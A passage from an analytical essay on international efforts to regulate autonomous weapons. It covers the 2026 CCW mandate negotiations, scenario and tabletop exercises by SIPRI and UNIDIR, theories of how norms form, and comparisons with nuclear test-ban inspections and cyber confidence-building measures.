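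- At about two on Saturday morning, the text was a mandate to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. According to JURIST, Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

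The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, but the CCW's parties will decide that after the drafting is finished. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate matters for the exercises because SIPRI designed its 2024 exercise to help states divide autonomous weapons between those two tiers. The group can still return to this two-tier approach, but supporters cannot cite the mandate to argue for it.

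Published counts of support measure different things. Minor (2025), in *Code and Conflict*, reported that over 120 states supported a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states supporting or open to one midway through the Review Conference. Fewer states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. There were 42 in September 2025, including France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, and over 70 a year later. None of these numbers was enough, because the forum decides by consensus.

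### Other forums

Fewer governments endorsed the latest REAIM document than the previous one. More than 60 countries, including the United States, supported the 2024 summit's Blueprint for Action. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the Pathways to Action, which was meant to put the ideas of the first two summits into practice. China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not sign, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

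UNIDIR had run its tabletop exercise at all five REAIM regional consultations in 2025, so support fell just after the series had reached more regions than ever. The exercises clearly did not produce a large increase in signatures, but they did not necessarily put anyone off either. The United States had changed government since 2024, and the two documents asked for different things.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there. More than 160 countries supported a 2023 resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons. In the resulting report, in August 2024, the Secretary-General repeated a call for a binding instrument by 2026. A second resolution, in 2024, led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025, open to states outside the CCW. Neither resolution started treaty negotiations.

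Regional meetings have usually gone further. Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025) lists conferences in Costa Rica and in Trinidad and Tobago in 2023, and in Sierra Leone in April 2024. All three ended with statements in favour of a binding treaty. In February 2025, a group of governments also endorsed the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems, a political commitment that is not legally binding.

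### The draft beside the exercises

The December 2025 text is the most useful version for a comparison, because its measures were still detailed.

| Subject | December 2025 text | Nearest result from an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Restrict use to "military objects" | SIPRI's group mostly accepted attacks on tanks in empty terrain; over half rejected any attack on objects such as armed pick-up trucks |
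| Area, time and scale | Limit duration, area and number of engagements | Many in SIPRI's group would accept more doubtful weapons under tight limits |
| Stopping the weapon | Allow timely deactivation "and/or" build in self-destruction or self-deactivation | UNIDIR's 2021 legal experts assumed a working communications link |
| Learning | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | SIPRI's group came close to agreeing on a ban on learning after activation |
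| Users' knowledge | Understand capabilities and limitations through testing and training | SIPRI's group largely agreed that users should know both the weapon and the area |
| Responsibility | Operate under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing legal duties | SIPRI's group wanted clear roles from data labelling to launch |
| Context | Judgement and control must be "context-appropriate" | UNIDIR's experts relaxed some demands when civilians were at less risk |
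| Automation bias | Prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible" | People in Holbrook's experiments reversed most judgements that a guessing robot disputed |

The resemblance is strong but not exact. The clause says "military objects", while the usual legal term is "military objectives". The ICRC treats the clause as an earlier version of the limit to military objectives by nature. Another lawyer could argue that a pick-up truck with a mounted gun is also a military object, and SIPRI's exercise showed how much depends on that classification. The restriction was gone from the draft by July, before the final day's deletions.

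The deactivation clause has a similar gap. Because of the words "and/or", a munition that nobody can call off would still satisfy the clause if it eventually shut itself down. A twenty-minute timer would be enough, even if an operator saw a soldier surrendering in the third minute and could not stop the munition.

The draft also covers knowledge of the area in less detail than knowledge of the weapon. It calls for testing, including realistic simulations, but has no separate duty to study how civilians move around the target zone. The need for such study was one of the few things SIPRI's participants largely agreed on, and negotiators could add the duty without settling the dispute over machine learning.

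The July draft went further than the exercises supported in one place, where it required traceability and explainability. SIPRI's group had split roughly in half over whether investigators must be able to explain a weapon's computations.

### Whether the exercises shaped the wording

Most of these ideas predate the exercises they resemble. In 2019 the CCW's parties adopted eleven Guiding Principles. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) quotes their agreement that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force "must be retained". The Guiding Principles also refer to a responsible chain of human command and control, and include operational context among the factors that affect how people and machines should interact. Parts of the December 2025 text repeat the Guiding Principles almost word for word.

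Proposals to limit targets, duration and area predate SIPRI's Stockholm exercise. The ICRC recommended such limits in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, along with a ban on weapons that target people. In its May 2023 report, the expert group told states to limit, when necessary, the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of operations. The Stockholm exercise took place eight months later, so it cannot be the source of the wording.

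The SIPRI and ICRC workshop of June 2019, which led to their 2020 report on the three kinds of control measure, is more likely to have had an influence. The ICRC published its position on autonomous weapons a year after that report, and since it was involved in both, the workshop probably had some effect. It is hard to say how much, because the ICRC had been holding expert meetings on these weapons for years and might have reached the same position without the workshop.

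Citations would be stronger evidence, but there are few. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper cites the ICRC's earlier papers, the group's drafts and a UN human rights briefing, but no exercise. The omission is notable because the paper argues for limiting targets to military objectives by nature, a point on which SIPRI's exercise could have supplied supporting evidence. UNODA's *What are LAWS?* lists UNIDIR's 2021 tabletop report among its resources, so a delegate could find it there, but the listing doesn't show that anyone used it.

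Egypt and Türkiye were the only countries to submit their own working papers to the group in 2026, according to UNODA's page for the sessions. Neither is listed among the participants in UNIDIR's 2020–2021 exercises, though both may have attended later ones.

People are the best-documented link between exercise designers and negotiators. The lawyer Netta Goussac co-wrote SIPRI's 2021 study of IHL and a 2025 UNIDIR study on the same subject. Persi Paoli and colleagues thank Goussac for legal feedback on the Compendium, and in March 2026 Goussac briefed delegates in Geneva on a SIPRI report about buying military AI, at an event organised with Canada's defence department. Funding is another link. The Compendium's funders include the Netherlands, which chaired the expert group, and Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the Review Conference. These links show that exercise designers and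 negotiators had many chances to exchange ideas, but not which ideas passed between them or in which direction.

Some ideas clearly moved from the talks to the exercises. UNIDIR took the Compendium's definition of an autonomous weapon from the December 2025 draft, and it hopes the scenarios will help states put the two-tier approach into practice. If a later draft resembles the conclusions of a Compendium session, that may be partly because delegates were already working from the earlier one.

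The timing of UNIDIR's 2026 workshops for delegates also gave them little chance to influence the draft. The four sessions lasted six hours in total, and the last ended at ten in the morning on 3 September. The chair circulated a revised draft that same day, and the Americans and Russians did their rewriting the next day. A delegate who wanted to use something learned in the last session would have had to defend it against two teams of ten lawyers.

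A discussion of specific weapons did accompany one change of wording. In May 2025 the draft described the weapons as able to "select and engage" targets. South Korea, Israel, Singapore and the United States wanted to add "identify". The Americans argued that loitering munitions can identify a target, while a simple contact mine explodes when anything touches it, and that old-fashioned mines already have their own rules. Austria objected that the extra word would exclude four of the five loitering munitions described in the chair's background paper. By December the draft included "identify" again. The chair's examples were technical descriptions and nobody played through a scenario, but delegates could see which weapons each wording would cover, and an exercise could help them in the same way.

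### Positions, doctrine and weapon reviews

There is no well-documented public case of a government changing its position because of a scenario exercise. The number of states willing to negotiate on the draft rose from 42 to over 70, but UNIDIR's workshops in Geneva don't explain the rise. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already counted over 70 states in August, including 66 parties to the CCW, before the workshops began. Earlier exercises may have helped persuade some of these states, but so may campaigners, allies, the approaching deadline, or the war in Ukraine.

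The regional statements have the same problem. The conferences in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone had called for a treaty before UNIDIR began its regional consultations on IHL in November 2024. A Latin American delegate who argued for a treaty at the Brasília exercise may have been repeating a position the region had taken the year before.

Paying for an exercise does not commit a government to a treaty. South Korea helped to fund the Compendium, yet in 2025 the campaign group Reaching Critical Will judged it to be among the countries that had consistently blocked treaty negotiations. South Korea did say that year that new rules were needed. An exercise may appeal to a country in this position because it makes the talks more precise without deciding whether their result will be binding.

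The evidence is weakest for doctrine. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest using the Compendium to develop or "stress-test" doctrine and rules of engagement, and to support legal reviews of weapons. No government has publicly reported doing so. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a ministry that found problems in its rules would have good reasons not to disclose them.

The most important recent change of doctrine came from the White House, and no exercise is known to have played a part in it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The 2023 version contained several provisions similar to those removed from the UN text, including one that relied on human judgement to check autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to 凤凰网. If the new directive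 drops the same provisions, that would help to explain the American deletions in Geneva.

The draft itself may change weapon reviews. If the group's new definition is as loose as Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!, states might have to review sensors and software that are not weapons. The chair told delegates that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts it. A tabletop exercise could cheaply test whether the two definitions lead to different reviews. The organiser would describe a network of drones, radars and software, and ask legal advisers from several countries to list the parts they would review under each definition.

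### Turning one finding into a rule

SIPRI's participants tended to object once more than one of three things was unpredictable: the target, the surroundings or the system. An illustrative rule based on this pattern might read:

1. Before activating the weapon, the commander shall check three conditions. Everything that fits the target profile is a military objective by nature. The commander has good reason to expect no civilians in the area while the weapon is active. Tests in similar surroundings have kept the weapon's errors within an agreed limit.
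2. If two or more conditions fail, nobody shall use the weapon.
3. If one condition fails, the commander shall reduce the area, the duration or the number of strikes to compensate, and record why this is enough.

The third condition differs from the finding. Bruun counted a system as unpredictable if it used machine learning to recognise targets, but the draft rule uses a test result instead, because about half of SIPRI's group did not think machine learning was a problem in itself. The table shows how much this change matters for SIPRI's six imaginary munitions, assuming they all pass their tests.

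| Munition | Failed conditions if machine learning counts as a failure | Failed conditions if passing the tests is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100, tanks in an empty zone | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha, tanks between two villages | 2 | 1 |
| Alpha, armed pick-up trucks on a highway | 3 | 2 |
| Beta-100, soldiers in trenches | 3 | 2 |
| Beta, officers in cities | 3 | 2 |
| Beta, civilians taking part in hostilities | 3 | 2 |

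Only the second munition changes category between the two versions of the rule. The first version prohibits it and the second allows it under tighter limits, and the experts had split between these two options. Both versions ban Beta-100, although half of the experts would have allowed it with strict limits.

A treaty supporter could object that this rule permits some autonomous weapons that target people, all of which the ICRC wants to ban. If a munition that attacks soldiers on an uninhabited mountain has done well in tests, it fails only the first condition, so a commander may use it. The munition could still kill someone who is wounded or surrendering.

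The ICRC would also object to treating the conditions as separate. In its working paper, it describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The commander may expect no civilians in the area because the only vehicle there has been carrying troops. If civilians replace the soldiers during the munition's flight, after the commander has finished checking, the first condition fails and causes the second to fail too.

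Human Rights Watch has a broader objection to rules about where a commander may use a munition. It told delegates in 2025 that once a weapon exists, it is likely to spread or be misused, even if its makers intended it only for remote places. Such rules do little to restrain whoever acquires the munition next.

The choice between "shall" and "should" would matter too. In *Box IV* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots campaign asked states to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" from the part of the draft on testing and reviews, because the phrase implies that the measures themselves are not obligations.

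The United States could object again that IHL contains no rule about counting conditions. Under existing law, the lawfulness of each attack is judged individually, and an attack that fails two conditions might still endanger fewer civilians than the artillery the commander would otherwise use. Russia would probably object that each state should decide for itself how to combine limits on targets, time and area.

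Military planners would have more practical complaints. The second condition treats one farmhouse in 20 square kilometres the same as a crowded market. An enemy could also exploit it by sending civilian vehicles into the area, so that a weapon that already failed one condition would fail two and could not be used. Sending them there to shield troops would itself break the law. The third condition depends on test results, which few armed forces would share.

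Some of these problems have technical solutions. For example, the drafters could replace "no civilians" with a limit on the expected number of people at risk, or let an independent body inspect the test results. Each change would make the rule harder to negotiate, and none would satisfy a government that opposes binding rules in principle.

Austria's idea of an annex might suit this material better. The annex could set out a few worked cases, each specifying a type of weapon, target and place, and explain which limits made the use acceptable or why none would. This would give South Korea the precision it asked for. Britain and Australia, which regard human control as a means of complying with the law, could accept the cases as guidance on existing duties. Treaty supporters would see guidance in an annex as a poor substitute for a ban on weapons that target people. Russia's delegation would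 not accept even the word "negotiate" in November.

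## Whether exercises help to build norms

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, and states can follow one without putting it in a treaty. An annex of worked cases could therefore matter without binding any government, if armed forces came to treat its limits as normal. Scholars disagree about where norms come from, and so about what a day of scenario exercises could add.

### Persuasion and the tipping point

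*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a three-stage life cycle for norms. First, advocates called norm entrepreneurs try to convince governments that a practice is wrong. If enough states agree, others join in a "norm cascade" because of pressure to conform, a wish for legitimacy or their leaders' self-esteem. Eventually the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone debates it, just as few people now ask whether armies should spare medical staff. Finnemore and Sikkink trace that norm to Henry Dunant, who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found the Red Cross, which had to persuade commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

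Many norms never reach the cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that it rarely starts before about one-third of states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to reach 20 countries, then spread to some 48 more in two decades. Support for a ban on anti-personnel landmines reached 60 states, about a third, in May 1997, and 124 had backed the treaty by December. Both campaigns succeeded, so they don't show how often a campaign passes one-third and then stalls.

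The campaign on autonomous weapons may be stalling in this way. More than 70 states, over one-third of the UN's 193 members, were willing to negotiate on the Geneva draft by September 2026, and over 120 have supported binding rules, yet no cascade has followed. Agreeing to negotiate is easier than adopting a rule, so these counts may overstate support for the norm itself.

It also matters which states agree. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. For landmines, the critical states were those that made or used them. Britain and France, both producers, came to support the norm in mid-1997, and it spread even though the United States didn't join. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons therefore need some military powers to agree, but not all of them.

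If norms spread this way, the most useful exercise is one that changes the mind of an official from a critical state. UNIDIR and SIPRI have not published comparisons of participants' opinions before and after a session, so nobody can tell whether this has happened. The format may also limit how persuasive the exercises are, because a table of operational variables contains mostly facts, and advocates who want to show that a practice is wrong also rely on empathy and moral conviction.

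### Norms that grow out of routine

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) object that scholars have looked for norms almost entirely in public debate. They argue that armed forces also create norms when they design, test and use weapons in a certain way until it seems normal. A procedural norm, about what works well in an organisation, can become a fundamental norm, about what is morally right. For example, a navy might let a ship's defences fire without approval because this is faster, and officials might later defend the practice as the proper way to protect a crew.

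Ingvild Bode, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, has since applied this argument to human control in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), which examines air defences, loitering munitions and decision-support software. An estimated 89 states operate air defences. As these became more automated, their operators went from controlling them to supervising them. Operators may now have nothing useful to do for long periods, then only a couple of seconds to decide. At least 15 militaries have loitering munitions. The anti-personnel models in Bode's sample can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, so a strike may happen long after the human decision to launch and far from where it was made. Bode concludes that states have come to accept reduced human control as appropriate, although nobody deliberately chose it.

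There is stronger evidence of what armed forces do than of what they consider proper. A navy may give its crew three seconds because it has no better defence against a missile, and still think three seconds far too short for an attack on a truck. How "reduced" the control is also depends on which forms of control are counted. The C-RAM's crew has little time to intervene, but the weapon's design and the limits on its use control much of what it does.

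Bode's argument is more persuasive when officials treat one weapon as a precedent for others. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) found that participants in the Geneva talks ignored existing weapons, distanced them from the debate or spoke of them approvingly, instead of scrutinising them. According to a summary of the research on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, some states presented existing practices as "best practices".

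The two theories can explain the same event differently. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 loitering munition as having autonomous and manual modes. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it to attack without human supervision, and STM replied that an operator fully performs the weapon's missions. Finnemore and Sikkink would treat that reply as evidence of a norm, because people don't justify themselves unless they expect disapproval. Bode emphasises that many loitering munitions appear to have a latent ability to attack without approval, which a force may eventually use. Both readings can be right, because a norm may change how a company describes its products without changing the products themselves.

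### Procedures, vocabulary and experts

If norms grow out of routine, an exercise affects them mainly through what its participants do when they return to work. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) use the term "tactical governance" for procedures inside defence organisations that, alongside treaties and other law, shape how technology develops. An officer who has worked through a scenario with a jammed munition might write a better rule for aborting attacks, which would not require a treaty.

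An exercise can also entrench existing practice. The Compendium's comparison with non-autonomous weapons is reasonable, but it makes today's artillery the benchmark, which may kill more civilians than people should accept. SIPRI's 2024 exercise used imaginary munitions and the Compendium does not specify a weapon, so neither directly examines the weapons that, in Bode's view, have already shaped the norm. An organiser could examine them by putting officers at a real air-defence console and asking them afterwards whether they had enough time to judge.

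Exercises can give officials from different countries a common vocabulary, but only if the words keep the same meaning. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025) warns that terms such as "commander" can drift from their meaning in international criminal law. In the Compendium's fog scenario, "risk to civilians" also covers wounded soldiers, and a delegate who learned the term there could bring the confusion into a negotiation on proportionality.

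Exercises may also help to form a community of experts. Finnemore and Sikkink cite a study of the clean-up of the Mediterranean, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. A similar network may be forming around autonomous weapons. Netta Goussac and Neil Davison, who have both co-written SIPRI reports on these weapons, are among the 49 contributors to the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). This toolkit from Bode's team, published in collaboration with SIPRI, recommends that limits on an AI system's use be set early in its development, that its developers and users exchange feedback regularly, and that training be continuous.

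The toolkit is based on the idea that well-chosen practices can strengthen human control, just as careless ones weaken it. It draws on surveys, interviews and workshops. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025), from an earlier stage of the work, includes the view that human decisions should not be reduced to a veto or a nominal approval. The contributors' agreement shows that specialists from different professions can settle on good practice, but not that any armed force has adopted it. Because the project assumed from the start that human agency should be strengthened, it could not test whether sceptics would agree.

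A community of experts can also filter out ideas that don't fit its members' training. Finnemore and Sikkink report that many World Bank economists resisted anti-poverty norms because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. SIPRI's lawyers said little about human dignity, perhaps for a similar reason.

### Practising inspections for a nuclear test

The best evidence that exercises can improve an international arrangement comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. If the treaty enters into force, a member can request an inspection to find out whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the ban, has rehearsed such inspections for years.

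The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization held its first large field exercise in 2008, in Kazakhstan. Reviews found that many parts of the inspection system still needed work, and the *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16* proposed priorities to the working group of states that oversees verification. *On-site inspection data flow, information handling and management during IFE14* (2015) describes how staff designed new ways of handling inspectors' data after the 2008 exercise, tested them, and used them in the next one, in Jordan in 2014.

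According to the CTBTO, the Jordan exercise covered every phase of an inspection and 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty lists. John Walker, the head of the evaluation team, told IPS that it clearly improved on the 2008 exercise. Smaller exercises followed in 2023 and 2024, after which 76 experts from 41 states spent five days turning the lessons into recommendations for refining the procedures, according to the CTBTO's *Lessons learned to action*. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment went to Namibia for a third large exercise, due to run from 10 October to 20 November 2026.

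These exercises had an advantage over those on autonomous weapons because one organisation ran them, recorded the faults, reported to its member states, changed the procedures and tested them again. It also had texts to check inspectors' behaviour against. In Global Issues' *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014), Gordon MacLeod, who managed the Jordan exercise, said that people's differing interpretations of the treaty, its protocol and the operations manual made inspections more complex. Delegates who work through a Compendium scenario have no agreed manual to interpret or correct.

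Even so, 18 years of field exercises have not brought the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force. Arms Control Today's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* explains that 44 named countries must ratify it first. Better inspections have not persuaded all of them to do so. The exercises improved ways to check compliance with a rule that negotiators had already agreed on in 1996. States still disagree on what to prohibit in autonomous weapons, so better procedures would not resolve the main dispute.

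### A contact list for cyber incidents

The UN has a directory of officials whom governments can contact about serious cyber incidents in other countries. In *Confidence-building measures*, Dominioni (2026) traces how simulations became part of it. A few states proposed simulation exercises early in a UN working group that met from 2021 to 2025. Most of the others did not support the idea, and some worried about sovereignty and misuse. The proposal became much more popular once its supporters presented it as a way to make the directory work better.

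The directory opened on 9 May 2024, when 92 states had named a contact. In June the UN's disarmament office emailed all the contacts and asked them to reply within 24 hours. The first simulation followed in March 2025. It was meant to show contacts how to use the directory and to clarify their roles, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*. In July the working group's consensus report called for regular email tests and simulations. By October more than 120 countries had named contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

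The simulation may have persuaded nobody, because support had grown before it took place. It is more useful as an example of how to introduce an exercise, because the organisers tied it to a modest function that states had already accepted. Even then, some states objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on other countries' actions. A rule on human approval could force a government to redesign or give up a weapon, whereas replying to an email doesn't commit it to any view of which cyber operations are lawful.

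States could keep a similar contact list for accidents with autonomous weapons. Participants in the REAIM consultations wanted governments to inform neighbouring states quickly after unintended harm. In an exercise, a munition might lose its link and drift towards a border, and the organiser would time how long a warning took to reach the right officer on the other side. States could agree to the list without first agreeing on a ban, but that also means the list would not bring them closer to one.

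### Texts by experts and by states

Participants in UNIDIR's IHL consultations discussed the Tallinn Manual and the Montreux Document as models for writing down rules without negotiating a treaty. The Tallinn Manual, first published in 2013, sets out how international law applies to cyber operations. A NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia invited lawyers to write it in a personal capacity. They agreed on a set of rules and recorded their disagreements in a commentary. Seventeen governments produced the Montreux Document in 2008, through a process that Switzerland and the ICRC started. It restates the legal duties that apply to private military companies and adds more than 70 good practices. Neither text is binding, and neither came mainly from scenario exercises.

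The Tallinn method would suit the legal answers missing from the Compendium, though they would represent only the views of the lawyers who wrote them. A text on the Montreux model would have government support, but governments would probably include only what they already accepted.

Both documents explain how existing law applies to an activity that will continue, but many governments want to prohibit some autonomous weapons. A similar document would suit Russia, which says existing law is enough, and the United States, which prefers voluntary norms. Supporters of new prohibitions could reasonably see it as a way to avoid adopting any.

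### Whether talking about conditions closes off a ban

Supporters of a ban have good reasons to distrust scenario exercises. A typical scenario starts with a military problem and offers an autonomous weapon as one way to solve it. The participants then attach conditions to the weapon's use, and almost every objection becomes a request for another condition, such as a shorter flight, a better sensor or a person watching the screen. Nobody has to decide whether a machine should ever select people to kill. By the end, the weapon looks manageable, and the officials who wrote the safeguards have a stake in believing that they work.

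The conditions may also create a false sense of security. Bode (2026) told a UN consultation in June that a person's presence when a weapon is deployed and used does not guarantee human judgement and control. An exercise could therefore make a weapon acceptable because it has an operator, even if that operator approves everything in practice. The weapon becomes harder to prohibit once armed forces have bought it, trained crews and written procedures. Bode and Huelss warned in 2018 that practices developing out of public view could make it harder to agree on binding rules.

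Governments' demands have changed in a way that fits this worry. Bode and Huelss counted 22 countries calling for a pre-emptive ban in November 2017. Far more now support binding rules, but many of them favour a two-tier approach that would permit some autonomous weapons. The exercises can have caused little of this change, because they have reached few officials. But if discussing conditions does weaken the case for a ban, the exercises are part of a much larger discussion that has weakened it.

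The history of landmines gives some support to both sides. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their restrictions on how armed forces may use mines. Many governments thought the result too weak, and in December 1997 a large group of them signed a complete ban, negotiated outside the CCW. Years of talk about conditions had not prevented the ban. But China, Russia and the United States stayed out of it and accepted the restrictions, which gave them a respectable alternative. Bode et al. (2023) think rules on autonomous weapons could also come from outside the CCW if a group of actors took the lead.

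Organisers have three main replies to the objection. The easiest is a disclaimer like the Compendium's. The Montreux Document has a similar statement about private military companies. A disclaimer makes the document harder to misquote, but it doesn't change what participants do in the exercise. People still deferred to Holbrook's robot even though it came with a warning.

Offering "off-limits" as an answer is a better safeguard, because it lets participants reject a weapon outright. SIPRI's form included this option, and participants unanimously rejected one of the six munitions, so the exercise did not lead them to accept every weapon. But they judged one invented weapon at a time. Somebody who opposes all autonomous weapons would have had to reject each one separately, and those answers could still be read as six separate judgements rather than a general objection. Asking participants about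 a general ban before and after the exercise would record that view properly.

Organisers can also include cases that most people will find unacceptable. These give supporters of a ban concrete examples, and an official who has never imagined a weapon that infers hostile intent from emotions may become more cautious. But an extreme case may make the others look moderate. A munition that hunts tanks in an empty valley may seem harmless beside one that reads faces in a crowd. Organisers could check for this effect by showing the cases to different groups in different orders.

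Bode's theory also gives a reason to hold exercises. If armed forces create norms through routine, refusing to discuss the weapons leaves those routines unexamined. Bode wants militaries to map where working with AI helps or hinders human judgement, and policymakers to make the ethical choices openly. An exercise could help with both, but only if participants were free to conclude that nobody should use the weapon. The Compendium's procedure is weaker here than SIPRI's because it has no form for rejecting a weapon and discourages general political debate.

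An experiment could test the objection by randomly assigning half of the participants to write conditions for a weapon's use and the other half to discuss whether to permit it at all, then asking everyone whether they support a ban. Suppose 60% of people support a ban after discussing permission, but only 40% do after writing conditions. A study with about 97 people in each half, or 194 in total, would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. UNIDIR's first series had 198 participants. If support fell only from 60% to 50%, each half would need about 390 people. The required numbers would be higher in practice, because people who discuss a question in the same room influence one another.

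### Exercises between rivals

Exercises might also reduce the risk of misunderstandings between hostile states, even if they never produce a rule. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, and the modern versions date from the Cold War. Autonomous weapons create a clear need for them, because if a munition crosses a border after losing its link, the other side has to guess whether this was an accident or an attack. Players in RAND's wargame made that harder to judge by loosening human control to show resolve.

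The documented examples from 2025 and 2026 come from related fields. The cyber simulation was for officials from every country that had named a contact, whatever its alliances. Xinhua reports that countries that had signed the test-ban treaty nominated people to act as inspectors in the Namibia exercise. UNIDIR's 2026 workshops in Geneva were open to all delegates, but there seems to be no public record of rival armed forces working through a scenario on autonomous weapons together. The best-documented cooperation between the United States and Russia on the subject that year was the long session in which they removed safeguards from the Geneva draft, which shows that rivals can understand each other and still agree to have fewer rules.

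Secrecy would limit what officers in a joint exercise could show each other. An army that explains when its munition will break off an attack also tells its enemy how to stop that attack. If the crews of air-defence radars knew which signals were in the Harpy's library, they could try to change their own signals. The officers would therefore have good reasons to be vague or to mislead each other. Using an invented munition avoids this problem, but then neither side learns how the other's real weapons behave.

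It is also hard to check what a state says about its software. A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can measure, but the wreck of a munition with both manual and autonomous modes may not show which mode was on. A software update could change such a munition's behaviour overnight.

Nuclear disarmament has a partial solution to a similar problem. In 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection of the dismantling of a nuclear warhead, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state. They were also developing an "information barrier", a device that measures a secret object but shows inspectors only whether it passes. A neutral laboratory could similarly run a munition's software on agreed recordings and report only whether it had spared every vehicle marked with a red cross. The result would apply only to the version tested, and the owner could later install a different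 one.

Rivals would find it easier to rehearse promises that they can check without knowing anything about each other's software. For example, two navies could agree to keep their autonomous munitions out of a busy shipping lane and practise the radio call for a weapon that strays into it. Each could then watch the lane on its own radar.
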